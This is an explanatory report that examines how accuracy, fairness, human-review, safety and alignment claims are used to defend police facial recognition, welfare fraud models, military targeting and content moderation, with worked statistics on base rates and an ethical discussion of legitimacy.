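# Claims of Safety, Precision and Alignment as Justifications for Harmful Uses of AI

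## What the claims are and where they are made

Police forces, welfare agencies, armies and online platforms use artificial intelligence in ways that can deprive people of their liberty, income, lives or ability to express themselves. When critics object, the organisation often replies that the system is accurate or fair, or that a trained member of staff checks everything it produces. Some of these replies are true, but they may not answer the objection.

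The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits, has a model that picks out suspicious requests for benefit advances. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), the department reported "minimal concerns" of discrimination. But the tables in that document show that the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 for checking at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and that referrals of the older group proved correct only 0.58 times as often.

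### Justifying claims and their forms

A justifying claim is a statement that a system has a good property, offered as a reason to permit the system's use in a disputed role. For example, a police chief makes a justifying claim by citing a model's error rate to defend the use of cameras, though an engineer could tell a colleague the same rate without making one. The property alone does not justify the use, because the argument also needs premises about the use itself.

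The disputed roles here are harmful ones, meaning that the system helps to inflict serious harm on people, such as arrest, loss of income, death or censorship. This includes harm that may be warranted, such as the arrest of a kidnapper, which most people want.

An accuracy claim is about how often the system gets the answer right. A fairness claim is about how its errors, or the people it singles out, are distributed across groups such as ages or ethnicities. A claim of human control means that a person, called a human in the loop, must approve the system's output before it takes effect. Armies speak of precision, which can mean that a weapon lands where its operator aimed it or that it hits the right target. A weapon aimed at the wrong house can be precise only in the first sense. Platforms publish detection rates, which are often the share of the posts they acted on that their software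 found before any user complained.

AI companies also make claims about a model itself, which their customers can then repeat in any field. Safety, in the engineering sense, is freedom from intolerable risk of harm to people, property or the environment in a stated use, so a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless it specifies the use. Alignment is the degree to which an AI model pursues the goals and values that its makers or users intend. This definition leaves out everyone else's goals and values, so a model that censors people effectively can be well aligned with the censor who uses it.

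Defenders often combine several forms of claim. London's Metropolitan Police did so in one press release, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, after winning a court case over its face-recognition cameras. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the technology "highly accurate", with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. He added that fairness was part of the design from the beginning and that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it.

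### Four fields

Live facial recognition cameras are the most visible case in policing. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold the police have chosen, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

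When the software makes a false match, it harms someone who happens to look like a person on the list. SE Londoner, a local news site, describes how officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Missed matches can also do harm, because a wanted man who walks past the camera undetected may go on to find another victim.

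Critics object to much more than errors. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil-liberties group, calls the cameras a mass surveillance tool and finds the scanning of three million people alarming in itself. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, one of its elected Green members, complains of unclear legal authority, missing transparency and a disproportionate effect on Black and brown communities. The police have a serious reply, since they count more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including more than 100 of sex offenders, and the court held that their policy complies with human rights law.

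Welfare fraud detection attracts fewer protests, perhaps because nobody can see it happening. The DWP model estimates the probability that a request for an advance on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. Taxpayers bear the cost of any fraud that is missed. People who ask for an advance are mostly new claimants who need money before their first regular payment. A wrong referral delays that money (by a median of one day, according to the department's figures, if staff then approve the request) or, worse, leads to a mistaken refusal.

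Critics dispute this role because they suspect the model is biased against some groups and cannot inspect it to check. DWP withholds the system's architecture from its public record of the tool under an exemption in freedom-of-information law. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had sent for investigation, what proportion of those cases investigators upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. According to the answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The answer gave none of the rates, and the word "directly" means it does not rule out a model that refers claims to staff.

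The department's best argument is that the model improves on the alternatives. Officials say it is around three times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, and that demanding full evidence from everybody would slow down every honest claimant. The department is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model that picks existing claims for review, again with the assurance that staff will make all decisions.

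In military targeting, software searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and other records, and suggests people or buildings that an army might attack. The American military's Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower task of picking out objects in drone footage. When a system mistakes people for fighters, they and their families and neighbours can be killed, with no chance to appeal. The law of war requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. Critics doubt that officers can do either properly when software proposes targets so quickly. Defenders reply that armies will fight regardless, and that better information spares civilians.

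Content moderation operates on a far larger scale, and each error does far less harm. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube use software to score posts, images and videos for signs of content such as terrorism, hatred and nudity, and they remove or hide many high-scoring items before anyone has looked at them. A wrong removal silences a speaker, who may be a journalist or a witness to a war crime, while a missed post leaves its target exposed to abuse. People dispute this use of AI because software that removes images of child abuse can also suppress lawful opinion, depending on where a company or government draws the line.

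### The measures

Accuracy claims in all four fields rest on the same four counts. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true positives | 4,950 false positives | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 false negatives | 94,050 true negatives | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

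Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, here 94,950 out of 100,000, or about 95%. A program that never flagged anybody would be more accurate, at 99%.

The system flags 900 of the 1,000 cases it should flag, a recall of 90%. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 cases it should not flag, a false positive rate of 5%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, is 900 of 5,850, or about 15%. Statisticians also call this last measure precision, but this report uses that word only for weapons. So out of every 20 people this 95%-accurate system flags, about 17 are honest.

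The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population under screening. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

positive predictive value = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the example, *b* is 1%. With the same software, positive predictive value would rise to 67% if *b* were 10% and fall below 2% if *b* were 0.1%. So when a supplier quotes a positive predictive value from one population, a buyer with a different population learns little from it.

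Two London trials of live facial recognition come close to a natural experiment on whether a low false positive rate means that alerts are reliable. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in Croydon with "just one false alert". The force's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. On the railway, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and also got one false match. That trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false positive rate was about 0.0002% in both trials, but positive predictive value was above 99% in Croydon, if each arrest began with a correct alert, and zero on the railway.

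The difference probably arose because few people on the railway watchlist walked past the cameras. The list covered only serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*), and the force said it had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy". But a high threshold also misses more wanted people, so low recall would produce the same result. We cannot tell from the alert counts which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras.

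The same number of false alerts can also be correctly reported as very different percentages, depending on what it is divided by. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The ten false ones were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which is the "false alert rate" that the force gave in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. They were also about 0.5% of the alerts, a rate some 1,600 times higher and close to the figure that SE Londoner gives for false alerts in 2025.

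### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics already have terms for the use of good properties as cover, modelled on "greenwashing", a company's pretence of caring for the environment. "Ethics washing" is the older and broader term. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that technology companies were promoting ethics as a softer alternative to binding law. Elettra Bietti accepted much of that complaint in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), but warned critics against dismissing ethical argument altogether because companies have abused it.

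Safetywashing means presenting something as safe, or as progress in safety, when it is not. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, did much to popularize the word. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise. The essay's AI example is a company that set out to train models to operate every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so the essay probably did not coin it. The author also conceded that greenwashing often does a little real good, and that some of the people who put up hotel signs about reusing towels earnestly care, which accusers tend to forget.

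When another writer took up the word in early 2023, a reader raised an objection that still stands. The reader argued that one can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. People could then use the word to attack anyone with a different view of safety, such as a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy, works on biased or faulty systems instead, and sincerely calls that AI safety. The writer granted the point but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is so clear either.

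The objection seriously weakens the charge of safetywashing when that charge is about motives, but it matters much less for checking particular claims. A person can ask whether a stated error rate is right, and what it measures, without having a theory of AI safety or a view on whether a police chief is sincere.

### False, untested and irrelevant claims

A justifying claim can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

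The claim can be false. Suppose the supplier of the system in the table above announced that 95% of the people it flags are fraudsters. The table shows that the true figure is 15%. The supplier could have made this error without lying, by mistaking the system's accuracy for its positive predictive value.

A claim can also be untested, meaning that nobody has made the measurement that would show whether it is true. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and religion. DWP could test its advances model for only one of them, age, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes evidence from Amnesty International that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The model may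 treat ethnic groups alike, but "we have found no racial bias" is true of any system that nobody has examined for it, so the statement should carry no weight until someone has tested the model.

A claim can also be true but irrelevant to a particular objection. Twelve false alerts in three million faces is a good answer to anyone who thinks the cameras constantly misidentify people. But it doesn't address Big Brother Watch's complaint that the police scan millions of people they don't suspect of anything, because a camera that made no mistakes would scan just as many.

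The IMA, a British body that monitors the rights of European citizens after Brexit, looked into concerns about nationality in the DWP's welfare model, and officials showed it classified material. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the IMA was assured that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That answers the suspicion that the department programmed the model to look for foreigners. But the department's own tables show that the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and that these referrals were no more likely to be correct. A model can produce this disparity without using nationality as an input if other details of a claim tend to correlate with nationality.

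## Whether a good property can justify a harmful use

Someone can accept that nationality is not an input to the DWP's model and still not know whether the department should use it. Getting from a fact about a system to a verdict on its use takes several more steps, which press releases usually leave out. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The system has a good property, such as accuracy, fairness or alignment.
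2. It will keep that property in real use.
3. Because of the property, the outcome will be less harmful than the baseline, which may be human practice, another tool or not doing the thing at all.
4. The role is one that somebody may legitimately perform.
5. So the deployment is justified.

The first three steps are mostly matters of fact, but the fourth is a moral and political claim that no test of the software can establish. If any one of the four steps fails, this argument fails, although the deployment might still be justified on other grounds.

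### Whether the property exists and lasts

Defenders and critics of an AI system often both assume that it works, without first checking whether it does. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call this the functionality assumption in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They searched a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure had reportedly done harm, and sorted the failures by cause. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had engineering faults, broke down in conditions their makers had not planned for, or never had the abilities the seller advertised.

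One of the cases began in 2014, when journalists found foreign students in Britain cheating on English tests by having other people sit them. The testing company, ETS, ran voice recognition software over 58,459 tests to find the impostors. It classed 58% of the tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which had nobody able to check these results, began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%, a difference of thousands of tests.

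A fairness audit can easily miss this kind of failure. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors of hiring software focus on a rule of thumb that each protected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and they rarely mention whether the predictions are accurate. Software that chose applicants at random would generally pass this test.

Defenders can fairly reply that the 283 cases don't show how often AI fails, just as a list of plane crashes doesn't show how risky flying is. AI has also improved a great deal since 2022, and the paper's description of worries about highly capable systems as "extremely premature" now looks dated. But a more capable model doesn't help if the necessary data don't exist. Software that predicts crime needs an accurate record of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has, because victims don't report every crime and the police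 record more crime in the places they patrol.

A system can also do well in an honest test and then badly in use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that its risk estimates were unreliable in hospitals other than those it was built for. Users can cause the problem too. In one year, police in Las Vegas ran almost half of their face-recognition searches on unsuitable photographs, so an error rate measured on good photographs would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of those searches. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some faults appear only in realistic conditions, so even an informative evaluation may not support firm claims about a product.

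The best answer to this objection is a field test, which takes measurements under real conditions of use. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran an unusually good one in American child protection, where workers must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, gave some workers a risk-prediction algorithm for these decisions. With the algorithm available, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance.

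The trial is valuable because it measured injuries to children, which matter more than the algorithm's accuracy. It also covered the second and third steps together by comparing outcomes with and without the tool. However, the result comes from one agency, and another agency with different staff or families might not get the same benefit.

### Choosing the baseline

The usual defence of an imperfect AI system is that people do worse, and in criminal justice there is plenty of evidence for this. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in a paper he co-wrote for America's National Bureau of Economic Research, describes judges who treat the same type of defendant very differently from one another, and whose own decisions vary from day to day. Before trial, judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, so a mediocre tool might improve on their decisions.

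So far, though, tools that advise judges have done little to improve their decisions. In a randomised trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a pretrial risk assessment tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool's risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. A review of the wider literature, *Man and Machine* (2026), finds that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even an accurate tool can't do much to reduce harm if judges mostly ignore it.

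Comparing software with a single human decision-maker can also be unfair to the existing system. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that institutions seldom leave serious decisions to one person's judgement. Because they know that individuals are biased and inconsistent, they add rules, colleagues and procedures for appeal. Software that decides better than the individual may still be worse than the whole system if it removes those protections. In one of the chapter's examples, an automated system decided who should get a state-funded carer. An assessor entered that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee, and a human reader would have noticed that the answer was misleading.

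For some uses, human practice is a poor baseline. London's police could not hire enough officers to compare three million passing faces with a watchlist, so most of that scanning would not happen without the cameras. The cameras should therefore be compared with no scanning, and anyone defending them has to show that the arrests are worth the intrusion, which is harder than showing that software recognises faces better than officers do.

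### The effect of volume

Automation usually makes decisions cheaper, and an organisation that can make decisions more cheaply may make many more of them. Suppose an agency replaces its staff with software that has half their error rate, and then handles ten times as many cases:

| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
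| Right decisions | 9,000 | 95,000 |

An agency that makes ten times as many decisions as before can truthfully say that it has halved its error rate, even though five times as many people suffer from its errors. In general, multiplying the number of decisions by *k* and the error rate by *m* multiplies the number of errors by *km*, which here is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

A defender will point to the last row of the table, since the right decisions have increased more than tenfold. Whether the expansion is worthwhile depends on how much good a right decision does, *g*, and how much harm a wrong one does, *h*. The software adds 86,000 right decisions and 4,000 wrong ones, so the expansion does more good than harm if 86,000*g* is greater than 4,000*h*, or *h* is less than 21.5 times *g*. An agency that recovers small overpayments could fail this test. Raji and colleagues describe Brian Russell, one of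 more than 20,000 people whom Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged for fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

The table also assumes that the extra cases resemble the old ones. An agency with time for only 10,000 cases will probably pick the most suspicious. As it adds less suspicious cases, the base rate falls, and so does the positive predictive value.

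Australia tried something like this nationally in 2016, with a data-matching system that did not use AI. The scheme, which the press called Robodebt, compared the income that benefit claimants had declared with tax records and calculated what they owed. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, reports that staff had been able to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected 783,000 assessments in its 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the old number. The error rate would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the number of errors from rising.

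Instead, the information got worse. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, and staff had previously asked claimants for payslips or written to their employers. Under the new system, claimants had to find and enter their fortnightly income themselves, sometimes for work they had done years before. If they didn't, the software spread their annual income evenly over the period. A man might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose his job and lawfully claim benefits. Averaging would make him appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no job, and so to owe money.

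Meers and colleagues worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australia's government. In 2017 they criticised the system's fairness and usability, but called the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available" to the department. This justification depended heavily on the information the department had. The scheme led to many recipients "being wrongly accused of owing money", according to the news agency AAP.

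Surveillance may be even more prone to this kind of growth. Bankston and Soltani, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, used the costs of different ways of tracking a person's location to argue for a legal limit. Soltani (2014), in *The Cost of Surveillance*, summarises their proposed rule that a new technique violates the reasonable expectation of privacy protected by American constitutional law if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper. The rule is crude, but it reflects the fact that the cost of surveillance once protected people whom the police had little reason to follow.

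Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, would cap the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. If a cap kept that number unchanged, halving the error rate would halve the number of errors.

### Two satires about mulching

Even if a system has a good property, keeps it when used, and makes fewer mistakes than people would, that may not be enough to justify a harmful use. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire meant to show why. It is written as a research paper about Logan-Nolan Industries, an imaginary company that turns old people into food. The company began with volunteers, whose families it paid, but ran short of them. It then built an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few friends, and estimates from photographs which of them are over 60. Drones seize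 anyone who is both "old and unloved" and take them to be mulched, or ground into a nutritious slurry.

Focus groups dislike the plan, and the company asks the researchers for help. The researchers apply fairness, accountability and transparency, the standards that many AI ethicists were then promoting.

To check for fairness, the engineers test the algorithm on 900 images and find that it selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 1.9% of Black transgender women. They add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the neglected groups, after which the algorithm selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The rates become similar because every other group's rate rises while the white men's stays the same. The unweighted average across the 30 groups in the paper's tables rises from 9% to about 50%, so the fairer algorithm would kill far more people.

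For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects anyone who does to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. The company cannot bring back someone it has already mulched, but it will supply another old person of equal "wholesomeness and social utility" at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its choice, including how many birthday cards the person received, and people can upload their own photographs to a website to see whether they would be selected.

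The satire is a counterexample to the belief that fairness, accountability and transparency are enough to make a system ethical. Anyone who holds that belief must either abandon it or accept mulching old people. Near the end, imaginary critics explain that the researchers treated every moral problem as a fault in the data or the design, and never asked whether killing old people was wrong in principle.

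The mulching example doesn't show that fairness is worthless, or that any real system is like mulching. Nearly everyone agrees that a company may not kill people for food. The disputed roles are harder to judge because somebody has to look for kidnappers and benefit fraud, and a biased system is worse in those roles than an unbiased one.

Two of the original authors returned to the idea with new colleagues in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). The paper satirizes pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make AI models reflect the differing values of many communities instead of one fixed set. Its imaginary product, ValueMulch, uses a language model to choose the victims. Customers pick a set of values from a menu that includes "Dignity-First Mulching" and "Productivity-Optimized Mulching", or upload their own.

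The company surveys 32 communities and measures error as the difference between the rate at which each group is mulched and the rate the community prefers. The published error is at most four percentage points for every group, including immigrants, disabled people and dissidents. By this measure, if a community wants its dissidents dead, a model that kills them at the preferred rate is well aligned.

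ValueMulch is well aligned in the same sense as the censor's model, and consulting more people does not help if most of them want to harm a minority. But the satire also mixes in a different criticism. ValueMulch's researchers replace complaints in the survey with computer-generated responses, so their claim to represent the community is false. Honest surveys would correct that, but they would not make the killing any more acceptable.

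Hong and colleagues object to treating values as a technical problem if doing so helps people do harm. They state in a footnote that they do not mean "that all alignment practices are evil". They don't show that researchers in pluralistic alignment would build whatever a community asked for, and a developer could combine local preferences with a fixed rule against killing. Somebody would then have to decide on the fixed rules, and the surveys cannot settle who that should be.

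### Alignment and the authority to govern

Mulching would be wrong whoever did it, but some acts are wrong only when the wrong person does them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of an excellent investor whose friend wastes money. The investor cares about the friend and would manage the friend's finances better, but is not entitled to take them over. Showing that someone would use a power accurately, fairly and efficiently does not establish that they should have it.

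Police forces and welfare agencies often have a good answer, because they already hold the power in question. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an organisation with a legitimate power may not need new permission just to exercise it with software. They think it does need new permission when the software changes the power or gives new people a share in it. American courts have used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to help decide whom to detain before trial. This gave its maker, a private company then called Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state.

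Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes a decision by private companies that may have been a good one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps that warned people about contact with an infected person needed Apple and Google's cooperation to work properly. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help public health officials trace contacts by hand. Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that choice, even if the companies weighed privacy and public health correctly. He concludes that making powerful systems "value-aligned" would not be enough to justify giving them high-stakes roles.

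The source of proper authority is harder to identify. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can provide it when the stakes are high, because a defendant can't take the case to a court that doesn't use the tool. They also don't expect to find reasons that every reasonable citizen would accept, since reasonable people disagree about how many innocent people a system may detain to catch one more who would reoffend. They put most of their hope in democratic decisions over which citizens have equal influence, but warn that these decisions may not produce good outcomes.

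In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which is about whether the people living under the system accept the authority of those who set its objectives. Social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but still faced a public revolt over their right to make the rules. Abiri therefore wants recognised public institutions to adopt the rules for important AI systems, explain them in familiar language, and give people an impartial way to challenge decisions.

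This is good advice for a government that wants its systems to survive, but public acceptance is weak evidence that a harmful role is justified. Abiri himself cites a survey experiment in China in which respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had the outward forms of law, without rights guarantees or independent courts. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against relying on acceptance because the public can be mistaken, especially about systems that companies keep secret. Justifying a system by claiming it is aligned therefore leaves open whether people will accept its authority and whether they should.

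### The harm-reduction reply

Defenders can try to justify a practice without claiming that it is legitimate. They can argue that if the practice will continue regardless, a better tool will spare some people harm, and refusing it on principle lets those people suffer so that others can avoid complicity. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for arguments of this kind. Apartheid South Africa had an illegitimate government, but it was still right for that government to enforce the law against murder. Lazar agrees that good results might override an objection to someone's power, though they would not remove it.

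Rejecting the child-protection algorithm would leave in place the agency's power over poor families, which critics may think is too great, and, if the trial is a guide, would put more children in hospital. Amsterdam's comparison of its welfare model with caseworkers relies on the same reasoning, as does the argument that weapons could be more humane than soldiers.

The argument that a harmful practice should be made safer because it will continue anyway depends largely on whether it really would continue, and on who is making the argument. A nurse who hands out clean needles cannot stop her patients from injecting drugs, but a police chief who defends better cameras because the force will scan faces anyway could stop the scanning. An organisation can't treat its own decision as inevitable and then offer to soften the effects. Hong and colleagues mock this reasoning through imaginary researchers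 who declare mulching inevitable and conclude that the best they can do is provide a diverse range of victims.

The better tool must also reduce total harm, counting any increase in use. The fairness repair in *A Mulching Proposal* fails even this test, because it spares nobody and selects many more people for mulching. Giving people more time to appeal would pass. Someone who wanted to abolish mulching could consistently campaign for a ten-day appeal window in the meantime, as long as the reform did not make abolition less likely.

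Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that debating fairness inside a fundamentally unjust institution can help sustain it, and that companies have found it easy to equalise their decisions between groups while ignoring broader objections. Their argument is a plausible prediction about politics, but they offer little evidence of how often it comes true. It is more certain that refusing a better tool would harm the people it would spare in the meantime.

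The reply is therefore strongest where ending the practice is not a serious option. Hardly anyone wants the state to stop investigating child abuse, so it makes sense to ask which method injures the fewest children. But people disagree about whether the police should use live facial recognition to scan crowds at all, and a defender who assumes that they will has given no argument on that question.

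## Accuracy claims in policing

Police forces that scan crowds with facial recognition usually defend it by quoting an error rate, which is often correct. The conclusions a rate supports depend on how the software decides that two faces match and on which people the police counted.

### How the software finds a match

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares that template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but poor light can lower the score of a true match, and pictures of people who look alike can score high. The police therefore have to choose the score at which the software issues an alert. A lower threshold helps them find more of the people they are looking for but also produces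 more false alerts.

Live recognition compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist, often of a few thousand people. In retrospective recognition, an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and searches for that face in a database. British forces run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software returns a list of candidates, and a trained operator decides whether any of them is the person in the picture.

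Testers measure recall with people who are on the list and the false positive rate with people who are not. For live recognition, that rate is the share of unlisted passers-by who set off an alert. For retrospective recognition, it is the share of searches for unlisted people that return at least one wrong candidate. A false match in a retrospective search mainly endangers someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture.

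### A million passers-by

Suppose that 1,000,000 people walk past a force's cameras, and that 100 of them are on its watchlist of 18,000. The software has a recall of 89% and raises one false alert for every 6,000 other faces. These numbers are invented, though the two rates are realistic. The software finds 89 of the 100 people on the watchlist and misses 11. It also raises about 167 false alerts among the other 999,900 people. That is about 178 errors in a million, so the software is 99.98% accurate. But 167 of its 256 alerts are false, which gives a positive predictive value of about 35%.

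The force could truthfully advertise a 99.98% accurate system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 6,000, and a campaigner could truthfully say that two thirds of its alerts are about the wrong person. The rate of one in 6,000 would interest someone deciding whether to walk down the street, and the share of wrong alerts would interest an officer deciding how to approach a person the system has flagged. The accuracy figure is almost useless to either of them, because the cameras would be 99.99% accurate if the police switched them off. A supplier could get an even better figure by counting comparisons. The software compared each face with 18,000 others, so it made only one false match in about 108 million comparisons.

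The invented rates are close to those in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), for which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested software that Essex Police use. The table below applies the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 18,000 to the same imaginary crowd.

| Threshold | Wanted people found, of 100 | False alerts | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
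|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 1,205 | 99.88% | 7% |
| 50 | 92 | 526 | 99.95% | 15% |
| 55 | 89 | 175 | 99.98% | 34% |
| 60 | 87 | 50 | 99.99% | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 would miss seven more wanted people and prevent 1,155 false alerts. Positive predictive value would rise ninefold, but accuracy would barely change. The laboratory also expects a watchlist of 1,800 people to produce a tenth as many false alerts as one of 18,000, because each passer-by could be mistaken for fewer people. Publishing an error rate without the threshold and the length of the watchlist therefore leaves out much of what determined it.

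### What police forces report

Real deployments have recently done much better than the imaginary one. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports on a trial from June to October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Wrong alerts made up 3.1% of all alerts, so the positive predictive value was about 97%.

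Interim figures from the same trial are similar. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition, reports 905,117 scans and eight wrong alerts. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026), from a Perth radio station, reports 209 alerts, so about 4% of the alerts were wrong at that stage.

By early 2025, Essex Police had made 383,356 match attempts with live facial recognition and received 61 alerts, all but one of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Early systems were far less accurate. Fortune (2018) reported that South Wales Police got ten correct alerts and seven false ones when they scanned the crowd at an Elvis festival.

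The improvement probably has several causes besides better software. The Western Australian watchlist had only about 4,000 people, and the force says it set a conservative threshold. People on the list were also fairly common in the crowds, since the cameras correctly picked out one listed person for every 4,900 faces, about twice the base rate in the imaginary example.

Police argue that the people facial recognition finds would otherwise have walked by. The Western Australian force made 122 arrests and found ten people whose welfare it wanted to check. During a press conference by its commissioner, Col Blanch, the system alerted officers to a woman in the crowd who was wanted for failing to appear in court. "People are being arrested because they are wanted," he said, according to Biometric Update. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports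 that he later said the nine false alerts had led to no arrests or complaints, though officers approached each person. Being approached by officers is a much smaller harm to a wrongly flagged person than being arrested.

These are good results, but "correct" means only that the software identified the right person. The force's list included people under legal restrictions as well as people it wanted to arrest. The force says it identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, equivalent to more than half of the 283 correct alerts. Monitoring sex offenders may be a good use of police time, but it serves a different purpose from catching fugitives, and the public might accept one and reject the other.

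The results also leave out recall, because the force doesn't know how many listed people its cameras missed. Nobody knows how many of the 122 people arrested would have been caught anyway. To estimate that, the force would have had to compare similar places or weeks with and without cameras. The Metropolitan Police also called ten London deployments between 2016 and 2019 "trials". In the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that the word is misleading for operations with real legal consequences for the people arrested.

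### Who gets the false alerts

A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. In 2019 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 suppliers. In searches of one face against many, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched, according to ID Tech Wire, a trade publication.

Suppliers have improved since then. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes narrowing gaps in accuracy between suppliers in NIST's latest results. But suppliers can become closer in accuracy while the differences between groups of people stay large. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which CaraComp cites, even the leading system in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European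 men between 35 and 50. That ratio is alarming, but it doesn't show how often either group gets a false positive, and if the men's rate is tiny, the women's may be small too.

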